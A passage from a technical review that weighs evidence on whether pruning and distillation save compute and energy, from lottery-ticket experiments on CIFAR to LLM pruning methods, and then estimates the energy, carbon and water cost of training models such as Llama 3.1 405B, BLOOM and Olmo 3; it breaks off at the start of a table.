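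Distillation did better than weight decay for convolutional networks. *DSD²* used a ResNet-18 as the teacher for a smaller network with 4.9 million weights. The student's training loss gave 80% of the weight to disagreement with the teacher's predictions and 20% to error on the labels. The student's accuracy no longer dipped and recovered as pruning continued, at any noise level on either CIFAR dataset. This did not require pruning the teacher.

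The second idea in *DSD²* is a stopping rule based on entropy. For each unit in the network, let p be the share of training pictures that activate it. Its entropy is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 if half the pictures activate the unit and 0 if all or none do. The average entropy stayed flat as long as the network could fit its training data and began to fall after the threshold. A developer can therefore ignore dips in accuracy until entropy has dropped to, say, 80% of its original value, and only then start watching accuracy.

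The table gives the costs for CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, in PFLOP. Both distilled students used the entropy rule.

| Method | Student | Teacher | Total | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when accuracy first falls | 4.88 | none | 4.88 | 60.2% |
| Prune to the end, keep the best | 48.84 | none | 48.84 | 74.5% |
| Distil from an unpruned teacher | 35.82 | 1.63 | 37.45 | 81.5% |
| Distil from a pruned teacher | 35.82 | 47.21 | 83.03 | 86.9% |

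Quétu and Tartaglione put the compute saving at about 25%, but that figure counts only the student. With an unpruned teacher included, the saving is 23%. With the pruned teacher, which gave the best accuracy, the total is 70% higher than for pruning to the end. They also count 1.63 PFLOP for one training of either network, although the teacher has more than twice as many weights as the student, so the true totals are probably higher. On CIFAR-10 with 10% or 50% noise, the student saved no compute over pruning to the end, even without counting the teacher.

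The improvement in accuracy is more convincing than the saving. An unpruned teacher raised accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points in all six combinations of data set and noise level. The compute-intensive pruned teacher made a further difference only in the noisier cases.

### Does 15% label noise decide how far to prune?

*DSD²* also claims that the best network lies in the light phase when label noise is below 15%, and consistently in the sweet phase when it is above 15%. If this held generally, a developer who knew the noise level would know how far to prune.

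The support for the threshold comes from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The sparsity of the most accurate network jumped from 86.6% at 10% and 12.5% noise to about 99.8% at 15%, 17.5%, 20% and 50%. But the same paper reports that on CIFAR-100 the best network was in the sweet phase only at 50% noise. At 20% it was still in the light phase, which contradicts the general claim.

The 15% figure therefore applies to one network on one data set. The difference plausibly arises because distinguishing a hundred classes takes more weights than distinguishing ten, so pruning destroys useful knowledge before it has removed all the memorised errors. If so, the right sparsity depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the noise, and a developer still has to search for it. A mistake wastes a lot of compute, since reaching 86.6% sparsity takes nine pruning rounds and reaching 99.8% takes 28.

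### What iterative pruning costs

Quétu and Tartaglione removed 20% of the remaining weights per round until they reached 99.9% sparsity. This takes 31 rounds, the smallest k for which 0.8^k ≤ 0.001. Each round includes a full retraining. The last column below assumes 160 epochs per training, as for their ResNet-18.

| Target sparsity | Pruning rounds | Trainings, including the first | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
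| 50% | 4 | 5 | 800 |
| 90% | 11 | 12 | 1,920 |
| 99% | 21 | 22 | 3,520 |
| 99.9% | 31 | 32 | 5,120 |

Later rounds take no less compute on ordinary hardware, because the zeros are scattered through the network and the chip multiplies by them like any other number. *DSD²* accordingly reports 48.84 PFLOP for a full pruning run, which equals 30 trainings at 1.63 PFLOP each.

Compare this with the search for the right small model, which pruning was supposed to avoid. Suppose a developer trains a series of dense networks from scratch, each with 20% fewer parameters than the one before. With the same data and number of epochs, training compute is roughly proportional to size, so the whole series costs

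1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … < 5

times as much as training the largest network. Pruning to 99.9% costs 32 times as much. (On hardware that could skip every zero, the pruning rounds would shrink in the same way and also cost less than five times as much.) Iterative pruning is therefore a poor way to save training compute. The case for it has to rest on the accuracy of the final network, or on later savings if developers run that network often enough.

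There is some evidence that the final network is better. Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, trained networks of many sizes with 20% label noise and pruned each one to its lowest test error. These are some of their results:

| Data | Weights before | Test error before | Weights after | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128,000 | 14.3% | 17,000 | 14.1% |
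| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 18.7% | 20,000 | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.7 million | 13.7% | 57,000 | 12.9% |
| MNIST | 45,000 | 10.5% | 6,100 | 4.8% |
| MNIST | 443,000 | 14.4% | 6,400 | 6.4% |
| MNIST | 8.8 million | 9.1% | 17,000 | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, a pruned network with 20,000 weights beat a dense one with 128,000, and even the dense one with 23.7 million. This supports pruning, at least when labels are noisy, but it is much weaker evidence for starting with a very large network. The 1.7-million-weight network had the worst error of the three before pruning, yet it ended up about as accurate as the one with 23.7 million, and smaller. On MNIST, the largest starting network produced the worst pruned one, and pruning slightly reduced its accuracy.

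Arora and colleagues emphasise how little the best pruned size varied, growing only about 3.5-fold when the starting size grew 200-fold. They treat this final size as the effective number of parameters a task needs, and it did increase with the number of classes in CIFAR-10. A developer would need to know this number before training to save any compute, but with their method they can find it only afterwards. For the study, the researchers trained about 300 models, or nearly 1,000 with repeats.

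### Cheaper ways to find sparse networks

Since 2024, researchers have made the search for sparse networks much cheaper. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, compared several methods on ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10, keeping only 1.44% of the weights. (Tanay Arora is not the Arora of the study on label noise.)

| Method | Epochs | Test accuracy |
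|---|---|---|
| Iterative pruning with rewinding | 3,058 | 80.9% |
| Three methods that prune before training | 160–161 | 62.6–70.2% |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 320 | 80.3% |
| Concrete Ticket Search, quick version | 180 | 79.0% |

Arora and Teuscher's method trains the dense network for a few epochs and then freezes its weights. It gives each weight a probability of being kept and adjusts these probabilities together so that the sparse network's outputs stay close to the dense network's. The older methods that prune before training score each weight separately, so they miss cases where two weights matter only in combination. Arora and Teuscher say their advantage over iterative pruning is clearest at very high sparsity. At 99.3% sparsity, their network was 74.0% accurate and took 8 minutes to produce, compared with 68.3% and 95 minutes for iterative pruning.

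Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, avoided repeated training by removing a few more of the smallest weights after every epoch of a single run. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the dense network's at sparsities from 70% to 85%. At 72.9% sparsity they reached 95.1%, compared with the 90.5% reported in the original lottery ticket paper. They did not rerun the older experiment, so part of that gap may come from different training settings, and the comparison with their own dense network is more reliable.

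At least for small image networks, these results make it hard to accept the view in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) that finding lottery tickets still requires the slow iterative process. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that winning tickets exist but class the hypothesis, like double descent, as an edge case with little direct use, since nobody has found a practical way to identify tickets before training. They report that Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should work on it as a research area. But they credit it with influencing more practical ways of compressing networks and adapting them to new tasks.

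Single-run pruning avoids most of the extra computation, but it still begins with the full network. Qureshi and colleagues first trained all of ResNet-18's weights, then kept the removed ones as zeros. On ordinary hardware, training with their method therefore takes about as much computation as training without pruning, and any savings come only when running the finished model.

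## Does pruning a large language model save compute and energy?

Iterative pruning requires dozens of retrainings, which would take far too much compute for a large language model. Developers usually remove up to about half of a trained model's weights instead, then retrain the rest once on much less text than the original training used. Whether this saves compute and energy overall depends on which weights they remove, which chip runs the pruned model, and whether the large model already existed.

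### Layers, channels and single weights

Structured pruning removes whole components. Minitron, a method from the chipmaker Nvidia, has two versions. To prune depth, developers run sample text through the model while skipping one group of consecutive layers at a time, then remove the group whose absence raises the loss least. The separate numbers that one layer passes to the next are called channels. To prune width, developers remove the channels that respond most weakly to the sample text.

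Minitron's developers then retrain the pruned model by distillation. It learns to reproduce the probabilities that the large model gives to every possible next token. These contain more information than the one token that actually came next. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the recipe to a Polish model, says Minitron needs less than 3% of the original training data.

Unstructured pruning removes single weights. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones, even though a small weight on a strong input can matter more than a large weight on a weak one. Wanda therefore scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, measured on sample text. A weight of 0.1 on an input of strength 50 scores 5, so it outranks a weight of 1 on an input of strength 2, which scores 2. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to the original.

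*Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who studied scarce text.) The full model averaged 74.0% on eight benchmarks. With half the weights removed and no retraining, it still averaged 67.5% with SparseGPT and 67.0% with Wanda. Minitron's depth pruning lowered the average to 35.4%, about the level of random guessing.

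### How quality falls as weights go

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to ten models of 1.3 to 30 billion parameters:

score after pruning = S × P × (1 − r)^α

S is the unpruned score, r is the fraction of the model removed, and P and α are fitted constants. The last two columns show the formula's results without retraining.

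| Task | α | P | Score kept, 30% pruned | Score kept, 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.22 | 0.95 | 88% | 82% |
| Language modelling | 0.73 | 0.76 | 59% | 46% |
| Question answering | 2.42 | 1.45 | 61% | 27% |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reasoning survives pruning well and suggest removing 60–70% of a model used for it. That looks like too much, because their reasoning tests are multiple-choice and guessing would average about 35%. LLaMA-7B scored 64% unpruned, and the formula predicts 52% after half the model is removed, a loss of about 40% of its lead over guessing. The question-answering test requires free-form answers, so guessing scores almost nothing, which probably explains some of the contrast with reasoning.

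The formula stops working when r exceeds 70–80%, because nearly every model collapses above that range. A short round of retraining lowered the exponent for language modelling from 0.73 to 0.47 but hardly changed the exponent for question answering.

Light pruning hurt newer small models such as LLaMA-3.2-3B more than larger, older ones. Sengupta and colleagues attribute this to less redundancy in efficient models. Developers also train newer models on much more text per parameter, which plausibly leaves fewer parameters unused. If so, the share of redundant parameters in a model depends on how it was trained.

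### Why zeros rarely save time

A graphics chip (GPU) multiplies matrices in solid blocks. To skip scattered zeros, it has to look up the position of every nonzero weight and fetch data in an irregular order. When only half the weights are zero, this overhead can outweigh the savings from skipping multiplications. General software for sparse matrices mostly targets matrices that are almost entirely zeros, according to *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026).

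One workaround is to store the weights without their zeros, put the zeros back once the weights reach the chip, and multiply as usual. This saves no arithmetic, but it reduces the data the chip has to fetch from memory, which is often the bottleneck when a model generates text. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) presents software for models with 50–70% of their weights removed and describes it as the first to beat ordinary dense multiplication on modern GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. Another option is 2:4 sparsity, which keeps exactly two of every four neighbouring weights. Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips have circuits for this pattern.

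Ordinary processors (CPUs) handle scattered zeros better. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports that a Llama 2 model ran about four times faster with 90% of its weights removed, but few models stay useful at that sparsity.

The methods that preserve quality best therefore tend to save the least time. In Sengupta and colleagues' tests at 90% pruning, depth pruning made some models over five times faster, while the speedup was about 1.4 times for width pruning and 1.2 times for unstructured pruning. Xu and colleagues timed training on Google's TPU chips with half the weights removed. Depth pruning made each training step 1.9 times faster and Minitron's width pruning made it 1.4 times faster, while removing individual weights made no difference to speed.

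### Pruning compared with training from scratch

A pruned model should be compared with a model of the same size trained from random starting weights. Xu and colleagues trained their own copy of the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, pruned it by half to about 4.5 billion parameters, and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained models from scratch with the pruned architecture, on the same 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on the eight benchmarks.

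| Method | What it removes | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, depth | Layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron, width | Channels | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | Channels and attention heads | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Mixed components | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | Two of every four weights | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
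| Wanda, unstructured | Single weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | Two of every four weights | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | Single weights | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

Pruned models beat the models trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens in every comparison, by 3.7 to 8.8 percentage points. When the models trained from scratch had longer runs, no gap reached two points. Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch can catch up with structured pruning, while removing single weights keeps an advantage. Their results support this only loosely. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, both structured methods, still beat the longer runs, while SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern, which removes single weights, lost to them. The benchmarks' sampling error gives each average a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, and the team ran each setting only once, so the smallest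 gaps could be due to chance.

The advantage of pruning also depends on how much the developer removes. With 50 billion tokens for each model, depth pruning led by 3.7 points when 50% was removed but had no lead at 81%. Width pruning still led by 5.1 points at 81%, so the paper's claim that the advantage nearly disappears at the highest pruning ratio is true only for depth pruning.

Matching the number of tokens hides a large difference in compute, because the pipeline spends 200 billion of its tokens on a model with 8 billion parameters. Using 6 × parameters × tokens, the structured methods cost:

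| Route to a 4.5-billion-parameter model | Training the parent (FLOP) | Training the small model (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a parent, prune, retrain | 9.6 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| Train from scratch on 250 billion tokens | none | 6.8 × 10^21 | 6.8 × 10^21 |
| Prune a model that already exists | already spent | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^21 |

The full pipeline takes about 60% more compute than the long run from scratch. With the same compute, the scratch model could train on about 406 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues also trained scratch models on 500 billion tokens, and those with the FLAP and Sheared LLaMA architectures scored 66.9% and 67.0%. Interpolating between the results at 250 and 500 billion tokens gives the scratch models roughly 66.4% and 66.5% at equal compute, compared with 66.5% and 65.9% for the pruned models. Structured pruning therefore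 loses its accuracy lead, although the FLAP-pruned model still predicted text better on one test than the scratch model trained on 500 billion tokens.

For the unstructured methods, a chip that cannot skip zeros computes with all 8 billion parameters throughout, so both routes take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and the original comparison is fair. But on such a chip neither model runs faster than the parent, which scored 68.6% before pruning, half a point more than the best pruned model. Removing individual weights therefore saves storage at most.

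Pruning is a much better choice when the parent model already exists. Xu and colleagues also pruned Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B with FLAP and retrained it on 50 billion tokens. The pruned model scored 68.3%, 3.2 points more than the same architecture trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens, and used a fifth of the new compute.

Pruning can also save compute for a company that plans to release models of several sizes. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the original Minitron paper, estimates that each smaller model needs 40 times fewer training tokens if developers prune it from the largest. For a family of 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters, this cuts total training compute by a factor of 1.8. The estimate leaves out the compute used to run the large model during distillation, but including it barely changes the result. A developer who wanted only the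 4-billion-parameter model would use about 3.7 times as much compute by training the largest model and pruning it as by training the small one directly.

Xu and colleagues retrained their pruned models without distillation, although distillation might have helped. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), a later Minitron paper, pruned Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion parameters and distilled it on 94 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that distillation would also help a model trained from scratch, so a fair test would use it for both models.

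### Pruning during training

Developers can also prune a model during training. Jin and colleagues tried 80 combinations of pruning schedule, sparsity and training length, removing the smallest weights step by step. The best general rule was to train the full model for the first quarter of the compute, prune during the next half, and train the remaining weights for the last quarter. Pruning earlier or later usually raised the final loss.

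They found that the Chinchilla formula still works if N becomes the average number of parameters over the whole of training:

L = E + A/N_avg^a + B/D^b

A model that starts large and ends small therefore reaches about the same loss as a dense model that stays at the average size. Both also take the same total compute to train, since compute depends on the same average. In 30 runs with models of 58 to 468 million parameters, the formula's predictions were off by 0.016 on average. In a larger test, a model that started with 1.14 billion parameters and was pruned to half that size matched a dense model 1.34 times its final size, with average scores of 42.42% and 42.45% on a set of reasoning and language tests.

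In principle, all of the benefit of pruning comes when the model runs. At 80% sparsity, the final model has half as many parameters as a dense model of equal quality. Jin and colleagues work through an example with a target loss of 1.89 and 100 trillion tokens of use. The last row adds a calculation for a chip that cannot skip zeros.

| Plan | Parameters processed per token in use | Training tokens | Training and use together (FLOP) |
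|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, least training compute | 70 billion | 4.3 trillion | 1.58 × 10^25 |
| Dense, least total compute | 23.5 billion | 24.4 trillion | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| Pruned by 80%, zeros skipped | 14 billion | 16.6 trillion | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| Pruned by 80%, zeros not skipped | 70 billion | 16.6 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Pruning takes 31% less compute than the best dense plan if the hardware skips every multiplication by zero, but 2.6 times as much if it skips none. Jin and colleagues' software set the removed weights to zero and still did the multiplications, so their savings are theoretical. The example also extrapolates from models with at most about a billion parameters.

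### Energy in service

Few researchers have directly measured how much energy pruned language models use. Speed can be used to estimate it indirectly, because *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) reports a correlation above 0.95 between energy use and running time on a given machine. In *GPrune-LLM* (2026), seven structured pruning methods each cut a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model roughly in half, which raised its output from 97 tokens per second to between 149 and 167. If the chip drew the same power before and after pruning, each token took 35–42% less energy.

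Tran, Jaumard and Delgado (2025), in *Energy-Aware LLMs*, measured the energy used by models that analysed faults in communication networks. Pruning individual weights in Llama 3 8B by setting them to zero reduced energy use by up to 38% compared with the unpruned model at 32 bits per weight. Storing the weights in 16 bits without pruning saved up to 40.5%, and combining the two saved up to 40.4%, so pruning seems to have added nothing to the saving from 16-bit storage. The 38% saving is also hard to reconcile with the small speed-ups that other teams measured from this kind of pruning.

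Quantisation keeps every parameter but stores each one less precisely, using fewer bits. Its effect on energy depends heavily on conditions such as how many requests the chips process at once. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of models on H100 chips. With 8 to 16 requests at once, the 8-bit versions used 13–56% more energy per token, because converting between formats took extra work and the chips were partly idle. With 65 to 256 requests at once, they used a median of 11% less.

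Results on other machines and tasks vary even more. *Sustainable LLM Inference for Edge AI* (2025) found savings of 52% and 54% for two small models on a low-power device. In *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs*, every form of quantisation increased the energy needed to repair computer programs, in one case by 1,524%.

Quantisation can also save energy indirectly, by freeing memory so that a chip can serve more requests at once (*Towards Sustainable NLP*, 2025). Chung and colleagues report that larger batches can reduce energy per token by a factor of three to five. Structured pruning frees memory too, so on a busy server it might save more energy than expected from the speed figures.

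Energy per token can be misleading if a compressed model needs more tokens to finish the job. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, gave 29 coding and data tasks to agents, models that work through a task in several steps with software tools. The 4-bit versions of two models used 6–16% less energy per token than the 8-bit versions. On one database query, the 4-bit model used 14% less per token but wrote 59% more tokens. After a small adjustment for energy used between model calls, the task took 29% more energy:

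0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 ≈ 1.29

In the worst case, the 4-bit model used 3.5 times as much energy per completed task. The extra tokens came from badly formed commands, needless repeats of tests and failed attempts. Pruned models could lose their energy savings in the same way. A pruned model that uses 40% less energy per token saves nothing once it needs 1.67 times as many tokens per completed task.

Distillation can save much more than either technique, because the small model may be a tiny fraction of the large one's size. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) estimates that on some mathematics, coding and agent tasks, small models use between a tenth and a hundredth of the energy of models above 100 billion parameters. A user gets that saving only if the small model is good enough for the task, and total energy use falls only if usage does not grow enough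 to cancel the saving.

Making the small model takes energy too. In *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026), a study of machine translation, spreading distillation over four GPUs raised its carbon footprint three- to fivefold without improving the trade-off between footprint and quality. The measured footprint also depends on which steps are counted. One test included the large model's work during distillation but not its original training, because the data needed to estimate the training footprint did not exist.

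Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of the work without deleting any parameters. They contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A chip can easily skip whole blocks, unlike scattered zeros. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, used 3.56 times less energy per token than a dense Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters. This saving is larger than the estimate for pruning a model by half. However, a version with 235 billion parameters and 22 billion active used more energy than the dense model because it needed more chips to hold its parameters.

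A mixture-of-experts model saves less energy when few people are using it. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, found that these models have high fixed energy use at low load, which larger batches spread over more tokens. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) reported that on a small device, OLMoE, which has 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters active, used 2.1 times as much energy per token as a dense model with about 1 billion parameters. Fetching experts from the full set used more energy than fetching the smaller dense model. Structured pruning permanently deletes parameters, so it suits phones and other small devices better, while a mixture of experts suits a busy data centre.

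## How much energy, carbon and water does training a very large model take?

The comparison of pruning with training from scratch counted arithmetic operations. To estimate the electricity, carbon and water behind those operations, we also need to know which chips ran them, how much power the chips drew, and where the electricity came from. Researchers usually start from accelerator-hours. An accelerator is a specialised chip such as a GPU, and a thousand of them running for a day add up to 24,000 accelerator-hours.

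### From chip-hours to carbon and water

Two multiplications give the operational emissions, which come from the electricity used to run the hardware:

energy = accelerator-hours × average power × overhead

operational emissions = energy × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide equivalent that power stations emit per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. Overhead is the electricity used by anything other than the accelerators. Its usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity entering the building divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and power conversion add 20% to the electricity the computers use.

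Multiplying GPU power by PUE alone leaves out the processors, memory and network equipment around the GPUs. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) therefore multiply measured GPU power by 1.74 to include this equipment, and then by a PUE of 1.2. The result is slightly more than double the measured GPU power.

Embodied emissions come from making the hardware. Researchers divide these emissions by the number of hours they expect the hardware to work, then assign each training run a share based on the hours it used. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) assumes embodied emissions of 463 kg for each GPU and its share of the server, or 13 grams per GPU-hour over four years.

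Water has two parts:

water = energy × (litres per kWh on site + litres per kWh at the power station)

Many data centres cool their chips by evaporating water, though those with closed cooling loops evaporate none. Most power stations also lose water, either through cooling or from hydroelectric reservoirs.

### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Nvidia's copy of the model card, the information sheet that Meta published with the model, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours at 700 watts:

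30.84 million hours × 0.7 kW ≈ 21.6 million kWh, or 21.6 GWh

The model card lists emissions of 8,930 tCO2e, which works out to 0.41 kg of CO2e per kWh. That factor must account for both the grid's carbon intensity and any overhead. Microsoft's page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which has the same figures, describes the 700 watts as peak power adjusted for overhead, but 700 watts is the H100's maximum power with no overhead added.

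On average, GPUs draw a little less than their maximum power. Morrison, Na and colleagues measured just over 600 watts per GPU during active training, falling to about 100 watts whenever the software saved a copy of the model. Assuming 600 watts per GPU and the overhead factors from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Meta's run would have used 38.6 GWh.

Metered data from the H100 section of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, suggest lower energy use. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026), that section used 10.3 GWh a year for 11.4 million GPU-hours, or 0.90 kWh per GPU-hour, including cooling. At that rate, Meta's run would have used 27.9 GWh. Many research projects share those chips, though, and their work may be less demanding than training a language model.

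The table applies the carbon intensities of four electricity grids to both energy estimates. The US average is from *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first LLaMA models. The figure for the United Arab Emirates is from *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2026), a study of an Arabic language model.

| Grid | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | Emissions at 27.9 GWh (tCO2e) | Emissions at 38.6 GWh (tCO2e) |
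|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2024 | 0.022 | 600 | 840 |
| Austin, Texas | 0.332 | 9,300 | 12,800 |
| US average | 0.385 | 10,700 | 14,900 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.600 | 16,700 | 23,200 |

The same training run would emit about 28 times as much carbon in the United Arab Emirates as in France, while disagreement over the overhead changes the emissions estimate by less than 40%.

Manufacturing adds about 400 tonnes at 13 grams per GPU-hour, or 530 tonnes at Léobet and colleagues' rate of 17 grams, which also covers storage, power equipment and cooling. Manufacturing would be 3–5% of the total in Texas, but between a third and nearly half in France.

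Generating the electricity would take 36,000 to 50,000 cubic metres of water at the 1.29 litres per kWh that Morrison, Na and colleagues use for Texas, or 86,000 to 120,000 at their 3.10 litres per kWh for Iowa. Cooling would add nothing with a closed loop, or 7,000 to 12,000 cubic metres at the rates typical of French data centres. An average American uses about 113 cubic metres a year, so the total would equal the yearly use of several hundred to just over a thousand people.

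### How 8,930 tonnes becomes zero

The 8,930 tonnes is a location-based figure, calculated from the grid that supplied the data centre. Meta's card also lists a market-based total of zero for this run. Market-based accounting counts the electricity a company has contracted to buy, and Meta matches all its use with renewable energy. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents, reproduces Meta's later card for Llama 4, which lists a location-based total of 1,999 tonnes and a market-based total of zero.

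A data centre whose owner buys renewable energy can still draw power from a gas-fired power station on a windless night. Meta's contracts did reduce emissions if they led someone to build wind or solar farms that would not otherwise exist, but the market-based total would be zero either way. *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025), by the French consultancy Carbone 4, argues that current accounting rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. The location-based figure is better for comparing training runs, because a developer can lower it only by using less electricity or a cleaner grid.

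### The 626,000-pound figure

The best-known emissions estimate is much smaller than Meta's and much less reliable. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that a Transformer "w/ neural architecture search", in which a program tries out many network designs to find a good one, emitted 626,155 pounds of CO2e (284 tonnes). Its estimate for training one large Transformer once, with 213 million parameters, was 192 pounds (87 kg).

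Both numbers appeared under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", which probably led people to confuse them. MIT's *Shrinking Deep Learning's Carbon Footprint*, a news article from August 2020, said that training a large deep-learning model produces 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, equal to the lifetime emissions of five cars. That figure was over 3,000 times too high for the model in question.

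The figure was also a poor estimate of the search itself. Strubell and colleagues knew that the search had run for 979 million training steps, and they converted these into time on a machine with eight older P100 GPUs:

979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours ≈ 274,000 hours

The large Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on that machine. But the search team had reported that a smaller model needed only 10 hours for the same number of steps on a single core of a Google TPU. Strubell and colleagues then applied the world-average data-centre energy overhead of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of the US grid, neither of which matched Google's data centres.

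Their own cost estimates pointed to the problem. They estimated that the search would cost $0.9–3.2 million on rented GPUs but $44,000–147,000 on rented TPUs, about a twentieth as much. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google recalculated the emissions for the hardware and smaller models the search had actually used, and got a far lower figure.

That correction applies to one search in 2019 and doesn't show that training always emits little carbon. Meta's disclosed run emitted 31 times the inflated figure. A less famous result from Strubell and colleagues has held up better. They examined the logs of a six-month project to develop a language-processing system and found 4,789 training jobs. Developing the system emitted 78,468 pounds of CO2 equivalent, compared with 39 pounds for training the final version once.

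### BLOOM

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was the first large language model to have a broader estimate of its carbon footprint. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) included emissions from manufacturing the hardware and from the power it draws while idle, which earlier estimates had mostly left out.

| Source | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tCO2e) |
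|---|---|---|
| GPUs at maximum power | 433 | 24.7 |
| Idle equipment | 257 | 14.6 |
| Manufacturing | not counted | 11.2 |
| Total | 690 | 50.5 |

The estimate of idle power compares the cluster's consumption in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW. The 14.6 tonnes seems to cover only the 64 kW. Counting the other 27 kW the same way would add about 6 tonnes.

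BLOOM's total is low for a model of its size because Jean Zay runs on French electricity, which emits an estimated 57 grams per kWh. Such differences between grids can make comparisons of emissions misleading. *LLaMA* gives 27 tonnes for BLOOM and 82 for OPT, a Meta model of similar size that trained on a dirtier grid. Dividing these figures by each grid's carbon intensity shows that BLOOM used about a third more electricity than OPT, although it emitted only a third as much. On the average US grid, BLOOM would have emitted about 182 tonnes and OPT 137.

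Even the broader account covers only one training run. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, that run caused about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing. The rest came from earlier training runs, evaluation and other work.

### Experiments, failed runs and flights

Lakim and colleagues included emissions from more than computing when they estimated the carbon footprint of Noor, a set of Arabic models with up to 13 billion parameters. They estimated 36.5 tonnes for the whole project. Training the final models accounted for 65% of this, flights for 18%, data storage for 12%, experiments for 4%, and the staff's own equipment for the small remainder. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* is dated 2026, but a workshop published it in May 2022.

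These shares depend on where each activity took place. The experiments and data processing used 13 MWh, mostly in Luxembourg, and emitted 1.6 tonnes. Storage used only 3.5 MWh but emitted 4.2 tonnes, because the data was stored in Bahrain. The flights were twelve round trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi. Lakim and colleagues say that doing all the computing in France would have cut the total to 14.9 tonnes, but their own inputs give a total of about 10 tonnes, with 3.3 tonnes from the project's 59 MWh at 56 grams per kWh and the rest from the flights.

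The 35% share is not a good guide to frontier models, because twelve round trips make up a large part of a 36-tonne project's emissions but would add less than 0.1% to those of Meta's run. The study also leaves out hardware manufacturing.

For larger projects, experiments and failed runs add much more to emissions than flights do. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, has published two accounts of its own models' emissions. The 2025 study by Morrison, Na and colleagues covered OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters. It put total emissions at 493 tonnes: 312 from final runs, 159 from 813 development runs and 22 from hardware manufacturing. They measured only GPU power, so they call their energy figures a lower bound.

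The 2026 study by Morrison, Smith and Strubell covered Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The whole project took 12.3 GWh:

| Part of the Olmo 3 project | Emissions (tCO2e) | Water (m³) |
|---|---|---|
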